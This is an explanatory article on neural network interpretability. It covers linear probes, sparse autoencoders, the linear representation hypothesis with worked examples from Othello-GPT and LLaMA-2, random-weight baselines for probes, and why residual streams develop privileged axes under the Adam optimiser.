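# What Makes a Neural Network's Internal Representations Readable: The Conditions for Extracting Features

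## Features, activations and what it means to extract one

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In much of this work, researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output and try to establish what they represent. When a language model processes a legal text, for example, these numbers may encode which language the text is in or whether the current sentence quotes a court ruling. Researchers call such properties features, and extracting a feature means recovering its value from the numbers. Whether anyone can do this depends heavily on how the network arranges the numbers, and training rewards good outputs whether or not that arrangement makes features easy to extract.

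### Layers, directions and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is an activation, written h, with m coordinates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a coordinate that comes directly out of such a non-linear function.

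Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on one token's vector alone. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

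The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token. The neurons are in the feedforward blocks, and each adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

An activation h with m coordinates is a point in m-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. The basic measurement is the inner product of the two, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. It is large when h extends far along the direction and zero when the two are perpendicular. Suppose a layer writes two features, with values f₁ and f₂, along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. The inner product of h with w₁ is f₁ + 0.6f₂, which mixes the two features. The inner product of h with v = (1, −0.75) is exactly f₁, because v is perpendicular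 to w₂. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction used to write it. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that real activations are approximately sums of this kind.

### Two tools: the probe and the sparse autoencoder

A read-out is any map from an activation to estimated feature values. The simplest in wide use is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher chooses a property, collects inputs labeled for it, records the activation h for each input, and fits a vector v and an offset c so that v·h + c predicts the label. The network stays fixed. For a property with several categories, the probe computes one such score per category and converts the scores into probabilities.

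A much-studied test case comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello with legal moves, without being given the board or the rules. Non-linear probes could read the state of each tile (black, white or empty) from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours" relative to the player to move. With the black and white labels, linear probes reach at most 75.0% accuracy at any layer, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most likely state, and a two-layer non-linear probe reaches 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reaches 99.6%.

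A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a wide hidden layer in which few units, called latents, are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁

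Each row of the matrix M is a direction of length one, and the rows together form the dictionary, which usually has more directions than h has coordinates. The first line, the encoder, takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds the biases b and sets negative values to zero, which gives the latents. The second line, the decoder, sums the directions, each weighted by its latent. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus α times the sum of the latents. The rows are fixed at length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents, without making the latents any sparser.

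Suppose an activation h = (2, 0.5) is encoded by three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each with a bias of −0.5. The inner products are 2, 0.5 and −1.6. Adding the biases gives 1.5, 0 and −2.1, and ReLU then gives latents of 1.5, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which misses h by 0.5 in each coordinate, for a squared error of 0.5. The loss is the squared error plus α times the sum of the latents, so with α = 1 it is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. With zero biases, the latents would be 2, 0.5 and 0 and the reconstruction would be exact, but the penalty would bring the loss to 2.5. The sparser encoding therefore has the lower loss at α = 1, while at α = 0.1 the losses are 0.65 and 0.25, which favors the exact one. Training adjusts M and b to reduce this loss over millions of activations, so the choice of α partly determines what the dictionary will contain.

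The latents have no labels. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from the text that activates it, then predict its activity on other text using only that description.

How well a read-out recovers a feature needs a score. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, use the coefficient of determination for each feature separately:

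R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the read-out does no better than always answering with the feature's average. Suppose a feature equals 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.09. A read-out that always answers 0 is right 90% of the time without detecting the feature at all, but its mean squared error is 0.1, so its R² is about −0.11. Computing R² requires the true feature values. Researchers have these for labelled properties and artificial data, but not for what an SAE finds in a language model, where the SAE's own loss measures only how well it reconstructs h.

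### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers have no agreed definition of the features these tools are supposed to find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task) among the things researchers call features. These uses of the word reflect three different ideas of what a feature is.

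The most natural definition of a feature is a property that people can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and also expects that strengthening or suppressing it will change the related behaviour. This definition is appealing because a feature that nobody can describe is of little use in an explanation. But in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It may well rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and it would be odd to say that the structure becomes a feature only when somebody names it.

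The alternative is to start from the network and call a feature any variable it computes with. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a feature as a unit of data that is useful for future computations. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. They still prefer it to the broadest definition, any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The variable a network uses can differ from the one a person would name. In Othello-GPT, linear probes find whether a disc belongs to the player to move, whereas a person watching the game would describe the disc as black or white. The value for the same black disc therefore changes at every turn.

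The third idea identifies features with whatever a sparse dictionary recovers, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls the dominant current usage. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds almost only to apostrophes, and deleting it from the residual stream mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token. Other latents respond to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't", so the dictionary has several entries for what a person would call one property. It may be useful for the network to distinguish these apostrophes, since different letters follow them, but the dictionary alone is not enough to show that it does, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size and a different size can give a different division.

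A feature is a property of the input whose value the network encodes in its activations, even if no one has named it and no tool has found it. This is loose enough to cover the useful cases, but it depends on what "encodes" means. Under this definition, d is the number of features a layer encodes, and k is the number active on one input.

### Information and legibility

Inserting an invertible function g directly after a layer, and its inverse directly before the next one, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. The new activation g(h) keeps all the information in the original activation h, because anyone who has g can recover h. But whether a researcher can read g(h) depends on g.

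If g multiplies h by an invertible matrix A, a refitted linear probe works as well as before, because replacing v with (A⁻¹)ᵀv gives exactly the same inner product. The change only affects methods that read one coordinate at a time. If g instead encrypts the stored digits of h, all the information is still there, but no linear probe will do better than chance on new inputs, and probably neither will any modest network trained on examples.

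A much gentler scrambling is enough to defeat linear probes. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, and replace the pair (a, b) with (ab, b). Multiplying the new numbers gives back a, but a has zero correlation with either of them. The best linear read-out of a therefore has an R² of 0, while a read-out that can multiply scores 1. Othello-GPT is a natural example. The colour of a disc is the product of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is, so an activation that holds these two along separate directions also holds the colour, but in a form that no linear probe can use. The accuracy of the linear probes for black and white fits this explanation. They reached about 75%, which is what a probe would score if it found every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest, since roughly half the tiles are empty on average over a whole game.

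Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, assigns h and g(h) the same value because it puts no limit on the reader's computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) add such a limit in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family of permitted predictors and measure how much access to h improves the best expected log-probability those predictors can achieve. If every function is permitted, this equals Shannon's quantity. If the predictors are linear with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. Computation such as decrypting a message can raise usable information, although it can never raise Shannon's. Presumably, a good part of what a network's layers do is raise usable information in this way.

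By contrast, it takes very little for a property to be merely present in the activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm also recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position of one layer, by trying candidates for each token in turn until one matches. The proof assumes smooth non-linear functions, and the result can fail if the numbers are rounded coarsely. But it holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones. Any property that the prompt determines is therefore present in the last token's activation even before training, so reporting that it is present only describes the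 prompt.

Researchers who probed language models for grammar had already met this difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an estimate of mutual information and concludes that one should always use the best available probe, without artificial constraints. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts the premise but argues that if the representation contains as much information about the grammar as the sentence does, optimising the probe for accuracy alone reveals nothing about the representation. The second argument seems stronger for anyone interested in the network itself. It implies that a probing result means little unless the permitted class of read-outs is stated, and that this class should be limited.

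Tests that intervene on a network's activations also need limits on the map used to interpret them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test in which researchers match parts of a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap those parts between inputs, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the matching can use any invertible map, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In its experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect score on this test for a grammatical task.

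### A ladder of claims

"The network represents X" can therefore mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim, four of which carry most of the discussion of features:

- The feature is present: some read-out, of any kind, predicts its value better than a predictor without access to h.
- The feature is accessible: a read-out from a stated class, such as linear maps, recovers it with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a stated tolerance ε.
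- Its direction is identified: the activations and the stated assumptions fix the direction along which the network writes the feature, up to order and scale.
- The feature is causally used: changing it inside the network changes later computation in the way its meaning predicts.

The remaining two levels concern whole explanations. One is whether a rebuilt activation can replace the original without changing the network's behaviour, and the other is whether an explanation based on features predicts the results of experiments that were not used to build it.

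In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probes showed that the state of each tile is present in the activations, and the relabelled linear probes showed that it is accessible to a linear read-out. Nanda and colleagues then tested causal use. They added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream to change one tile, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, flipping a disc's owner this way gave an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the intervention. Because the probes were trained with labels, their success does not show whether the activations alone would identify these directions over some other set.

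So a feature can meet the highest level while a lower one remains untested, and Shi and colleagues state that their levels do not form a chain of implications. A later layer may also use a feature that no permitted read-out recovers within the chosen tolerance. A low score for a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent, as in the case of the colour of the Othello discs.

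## Concepts as directions: the linear representation hypothesis

For a layer with d features, the linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that an input x with the feature values f₁(x), …, f_d(x) produces the activation

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d

where each wᵢ is a direction that stays the same for every input. If a language model follows this formula and has a feature for French text, then switching from English to French moves the activation the same way in a recipe as in a court ruling.

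Every network satisfies the formula if the coordinates of h count as features, because any activation is exactly a sum of the m coordinate axes, each scaled by one coordinate of h. The formula becomes a real claim when the features are properties that a researcher can specify without looking at the activations, or variables that later layers have been shown to use.

### Writing a feature and reading it back

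Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the formula above, which constrains how the network writes features. Linear access constrains how anyone can read them: for each feature there must be a vector vᵢ whose inner product with h is within a small tolerance of fᵢ. Researchers have often treated these claims as equivalent. Substituting the formula into the read-out shows why they are not:

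vᵢ·h = f₁(vᵢ·w₁) + f₂(vᵢ·w₂) + … + f_d(vᵢ·w_d)

The read-out is accurate if vᵢ·wᵢ is close to 1 and the inner product of vᵢ with every other writing direction is close to 0. The writing directions can still overlap, as in the previous section's two-feature example.

Linear read-outs can fail when a layer has more features than coordinates. Suppose a layer with two coordinates represents three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each input activates only one of them, with a positive value. A linear read-out for the feature along (1, 0) must ignore the one along (0, 1), so v must be (1, 0). But this v also responds fully to the feature along (1, 1). So no linear map can read all three features, even though the layer represents them linearly. A non-linear read-out can recover all three, because the smaller of the two coordinates is the value of the feature along (1, 1), and subtracting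 it from each coordinate gives the other two values. Garg and colleagues prove that linear read-outs generally require more coordinates than unrestricted ones.

A feature can also be linearly readable without having a fixed direction. If a layer stores one feature as h = (f, f²), the first coordinate gives f exactly. But raising f from 0 to 1 moves the activation by (1, 1), while raising it from 1 to 2 moves it by (1, 3), so changes in the feature don't follow a single direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for image models. A linear classifier can separate the values of a concept in many modern models, but this does not guarantee that changing the concept always moves the activation along the same line. An even stricter condition is that the change always adds the same vector, so its length is fixed too.

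### Some features or all of them

The hypothesis also comes in weak and strong versions. The weak version, that networks represent some features linearly, has plenty of support. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists linear read-outs in language models for places, dates and whether a statement is true, and reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in training. The strong version is that networks represent all of their features linearly. One clear exception would refute it, no matter how many linear features have been found. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to work on features that do not fit on a single line, such as circular ones.

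Some tools require a stronger version of the hypothesis than others. A linear probe for one property requires only that the property be linearly accessible. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the whole activation from directions, so it relies on something much closer to the strong version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as the same.

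### From word analogies to counterfactual pairs

The idea predates transformers. Earlier language models gave each word one fixed vector, learned from the text in which the word appears. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues argued that the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", and that the same holds for other such pairs. The direction these steps share seems to represent gender.

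Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a definition. They found that researchers used "linear" in three senses: that word pairs differing in one concept have parallel vector differences, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. Their framework connects all three at the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word y is proportional to exp(h·u_y). Here h is the activation after the last layer, and u_y is the vector for y in the final matrix.

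A concept, in their definition, is anything that can vary on its own, and a counterfactual pair consists of two outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The concept has a linear representation if there is a direction g such that the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of g for every pair. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

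log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king) = α(h·g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So the direction shared by the word pairs is also a linear probe for the concept. It even avoids a common fault of fitted probes. If the French text in a dataset is mostly about men, a probe for gender may partly detect French, but the direction from the word pairs has no such correlation to learn. The paper proves a matching result for contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The difference between their activations gives a direction that changes the target concept and leaves unrelated ones alone.

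Park and colleagues tested the definition on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Twenty-two concepts came from a published set of analogies, four were language pairs and one was word frequency. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then measured how far the difference between the pair's two vectors extended along it. For 26 concepts, these differences lined up with the direction substantially better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, which may be because a car and its engine do not differ in one property the way "king" and "queen" do.

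These results concern the vocabulary vectors and the activation after the last layer, whereas most interpretability work studies earlier layers. They also require pairs of single-token words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, drop that requirement by estimating a direction from differences between activations, each scaled to length one. Many concepts, such as being an animal, also have no natural opposite to pair with. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the definition to such concepts and test it on more than 900 of them in two newer families of models.

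### Which angles mean anything

Training does not determine the angle between two concepts' directions, so the angle alone is not a reliable way to compare the concepts. As with the refitted probe in the previous section, multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix leaves the predictions unchanged if the activations change to compensate. Suppose the directions for gender and language are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A matrix that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) reduces the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either value.

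But parallel vectors stay parallel under any such matrix, so a definition based on parallel differences avoids this problem. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a related theorem: under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none of them.

To give angles a meaning, Park and colleagues require concepts that can vary freely of each other to be perpendicular. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept tells us little about the other. This leads them to replace the ordinary inner product of a and b with

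⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary vectors. The assumptions permit a whole family of inner products, and the paper gives no principle for singling out this one. Under it, most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly perpendicular, while groups of related concepts, such as verb forms, are not.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, objects that the same orthogonality appears "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". This seriously weakens the evidence from right angles, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Dozens of differences pointing the same way are better evidence for the hypothesis, since that would be very unlikely by chance.

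### Why training might produce directions

A common argument for linear representation, made by Elhage and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition*, starts from the network's architecture. Each neuron takes the inner product of its input with a fixed vector of weights before applying its non-linear function, so a single neuron in a later layer can pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step. The premise about the architecture is correct.

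The conclusion is weaker than it looks. The argument favours linear access, which a layer could provide while storing the feature along a curve, as with h = (f, f²). It also doesn't rule out non-linear storage, because a feedforward block contains many neurons and can combine them. In the example with three features in two coordinates, the block needs the smaller of h₁ and h₂, which equals h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂), so one extra neuron is enough. Non-linear storage thus requires extra neurons, and its benefits may or may not be large enough for training to favour it.

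*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives parallel differences from the training objective. In the paper's simplified model of language, every word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender. The model has one vector per context and one per word, and computes probabilities from their inner products, as LLaMA-2 does.

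Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts, and that the model has learned the correct odds of female to male in every context h that leaves gender open. Then

h·(u_queen − u_king) = h·(u_woman − u_man)

because both sides equal the logarithm of the same odds. The two differences must be identical, apart from any component perpendicular to all such contexts. The proof is short, but independence is a lot to ask of real text, where most monarchs in history books are men. Jiang and colleagues themselves consider it too strict to require matching odds in every context.

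Their main result therefore relies on gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. In a context that settles the next word as female, "king" should have a probability of zero relative to "queen", and in a context that settles it as male, the reverse. The model computes this relative probability as an exponential, which never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. The two contexts are the same for every pair of words that differs only in gender, so the optimisation problem is too. By a known theorem, gradient descent on a problem of this form converges to the same direction from any starting point, so all the gender differences become parallel in the limit. If training also adjusts the context vectors, the difference between the two converges to that direction too, provided that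 all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy this condition.

Several premises are further from real networks:

- Each context has its own freely adjustable vector. A transformer has to compute the vector from the text, using weights that all contexts share.
- Each word fixes the value of every concept. "Sheep" can be singular or plural, so this fails in ordinary English.
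- The theorem covers one part of the training loss, in the limit of unlimited training, and says nothing about the layers in the middle of a network.

Simulations suggest that the result also holds when the concepts are not independent. With three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the word differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity (the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length one) of 0.97 or more. The vectors in these runs had as many coordinates as there were concepts, but runs with fewer coordinates still produced reasonably linear representations.

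Jiang and colleagues compared LLaMA-2's activations for the same sentences in two languages. The average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with related directions in the vocabulary than with unrelated ones, though much less closely than in the simulations. This is good evidence that next-token training pushes the final layer towards parallel directions. It is still unclear whether the same pressure accounts for the directions that researchers find in earlier layers.

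### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is a useful test of the hypothesis because it first looked like a counterexample. As the previous section described, linear probes can read the network's representation of the board when the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), who trained the network, used different labels, so their linear probes failed and they concluded that the representation was non-linear.

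The rules of the game suggest why a network would use these variables. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. This rule is the same at every turn when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", but a network that predicts both players' moves would need separate rules for odd and even moves if it used black and white.

Nanda and colleagues found traces of the same variables elsewhere in the network, which has eight layers and 512 coordinates. Some of its attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so their pattern alternates from turn to turn. The linear probe scores 90.9% at the earliest point tested, and its score rises until near the end of the network, which suggests that the network computes the board state over several layers.

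The "empty" direction has a simple origin. A square stops being empty when somebody plays on it, and each token names the square played. The first attention block copies this information forward from earlier moves. The vector it writes for a played square points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe that distinguishes empty from occupied squares scores 76.8% just before this block and 98.9% just after it. The researchers could trace this direction back to the weights that produce it, which is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone.

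They also found a direction nobody had been looking for, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the legal moves on a board altered to match.

The board representation explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when few empty squares remain and a larger share of them are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changes the network's moves in these positions, so it seems to use the board representation and the shortcuts together.

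The Othello result supports the weak version of the hypothesis but complicates the strong one. It shows that a linear probe may fail because researchers chose a poor variable to probe for. But if defenders of the strong version can always reply that some other variable would be represented linearly, no experiment can count against the strong version. Any replacement variable therefore needs evidence beyond the probe result that suggested it. "Mine" and "yours" have such evidence, because adding their directions to the residual stream changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require.

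### Random networks and reverse prediction

A successful linear probe can also mislead, because its accuracy may come from the network's width rather than from anything the network has learned. If each unit of a layer computes a fixed random function of the input, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough units such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses this classical result to argue that probe accuracy alone is too permissive a test of linear representation.

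They demonstrate the problem in a simulation with two hidden values drawn uniformly from a square. The values pass through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. They then fit a linear probe to recover the hidden values from the network's output. When the network's weights are random, the probe's R² is close to 1 by a width of about 100. At that width, the R² is no higher for a network trained to output the hidden values.

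The two networks nevertheless arrange the values differently. When the trained network has a suitable penalty on its weights, the square of hidden values lies almost flat in activation space. In the random network the square forms a curved surface, but the probe can still read both values from it, much as it could read f from (f, f²). Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a "linear world model", in which the chosen properties account linearly for most of the variance in the activations. They propose three tests for it.

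Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's inputs and outputs. It predicts the whole activation from the properties, and its R² is the share of the activation's total variance that this prediction explains. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and two hold the properties' values while the other 98 hold unrelated information, the forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 0.02.

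Spectral concentration measures the share of each leading principal component that the properties explain, averaged over the components. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The test uses as many of them as there are properties, rescaled to equal variance. The remaining test checks whether a probe fitted under one condition works under another. In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues fit the probe to points near the centre of the square and test it on points further out.

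At a width of 1,024, the forward R² is 1.00 for every network in the simulation. The reverse R² is 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for one with random weights. The proposed explanation is that reading a value from a low-variance direction takes large read-out weights, so penalising those weights pushes the hidden values into the directions with the most variance. The other two tests separate the networks less well at this width. The random network's spectral score reaches 0.71, and its probe transfers almost as well as a trained network's.

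For a realistic case, Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and probed for the 12 numbers that give their positions. They mainly studied the 768-coordinate activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The table compares DINOv3 with a network that has the same architecture but random weights.

| Measure | Pretrained DINOv3 | Random weights |
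|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 (0.66 with a tuned probe) |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Probe's correlation with true positions, same drawing style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same correlation, new drawing style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Judging by the forward scores, 768 random coordinates are not enough to match a trained network here, so the simulation's width of 100 does not apply to 12 positions in an image. But a network that had learned nothing still scored 0.66, which is high enough that a researcher without this comparison might well have taken it as evidence of learning.

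The reverse scores should also be compared with a ceiling, because 12 properties cannot linearly explain more variance than the 12 largest principal components contain. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reaches 35% of this ceiling and its random counterpart reaches 5%. On photographs of faces, pretrained models reach 28% to 36%, compared with 7% to 11% for random ones. On two standard sets of artificial images, however, the pretrained model has a higher forward R² than the random one but a lower reverse R². Across all the datasets, no pretrained model reaches much more than half of its ceiling.

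These low reverse scores are not evidence against linear representation, because reverse predictivity measures how much of an activation a set of properties accounts for, not whether the network writes each property along a direction. If a layer writes 1,000 independent features of equal variance along perpendicular directions, the formula at the start of this section holds exactly, yet any 12 of the features explain only 1.2% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures underrate features that are rarely active or share directions with others, and they do not expect a general-purpose model to devote most of its activations to one chosen set. Larger versions of DINOv3 have a higher forward R² for the positions and a lower reverse R², as we would expect if they encode the positions better and also encode much more other information.

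The objection to relying on probe scores alone also applies to Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues fit a linear probe to a network with random weights, and it scored about 35%. Always guessing the most likely state would score far higher, so this baseline probably understates what a well-fitted probe could extract from random weights. The edits to the residual stream and the link between the "empty" direction and the first attention block are stronger evidence for the Othello directions, because neither follows from the width of the network.

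## When single neurons carry meaning and when they do not

The feature directions of the previous section can point anywhere in activation space. If each one lay along a coordinate axis, a researcher could study a network one neuron at a time. It is reasonable to expect this alignment only if something makes the axes different from other directions. Researchers call a coordinate system a privileged basis when the architecture or the training method treats it differently from its rotations.

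### What a non-linearity does to the axes

ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns h = (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate h by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns the original (1, −1). ReLU in the rotated coordinates is therefore a different function, so rotating the inputs to a network's neurons generally changes what the network computes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, conclude that neurons are more likely than other directions to have a meaning of their own, though this doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron does.

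No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation R as a refitted linear probe can. For example, a block that read h with a matrix A can read Rh with ARᵀ. The outputs stay the same, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. We would expect a typical feature to be spread over all m coordinates, with about 1/√m of its size in each, or 3% in a stream of 1,280 coordinates.

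Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 makes verbs agree with their subjects ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They looked for the smallest set of coordinates that preserves this behaviour when every other coordinate is fixed at its average. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the feedforward blocks' outputs, even though only one matrix separates the two. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is about as few as with SAE latents. The experiment shows that the neuron axes are useful for describing this one computation. It leaves open whether each neuron has one meaning, because the same 200 neurons may respond to many other things in other text.

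### Special axes where there should be none

In practice, residual streams have special axes. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-coordinate residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in the test text.

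They also used kurtosis, a measure that needs no threshold. The kurtosis of a set of numbers is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space are close to normally distributed, so a stream without special axes should score about 3. The model's activations scored far higher, but they scored almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

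Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the extreme values. The first was layer normalisation, the usual method for rescaling the stream before each block uses it, which learns a separate scale for each coordinate. A version with one shared scale performed just as well, and the extreme values remained. The second was rounding. A computer loses digits when it adds large and small numbers, so it might be useful to keep them in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model, which mixes the coordinates, hardly changed its loss.

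They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. Both performed as well as the ordinary model and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream. In the model where all blocks shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in. In the model where every read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of them remained. So the special axes develop when many blocks work in the same coordinates, and the network can perform well without them.

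This left Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, as the main suspected cause. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Ignoring the sign, gradient descent moves along (1, 0.1), while Adam's first step is equally large for both weights and so points along (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.64, 0.78). Adam again takes equal steps in both coordinates, but after rotating back, the step points along (1, 0). So the direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes.

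Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which does not depend on the choice of axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. They trained both models to the same loss, which took gradient descent about 16 times as many steps, so undertraining doesn't explain the difference.

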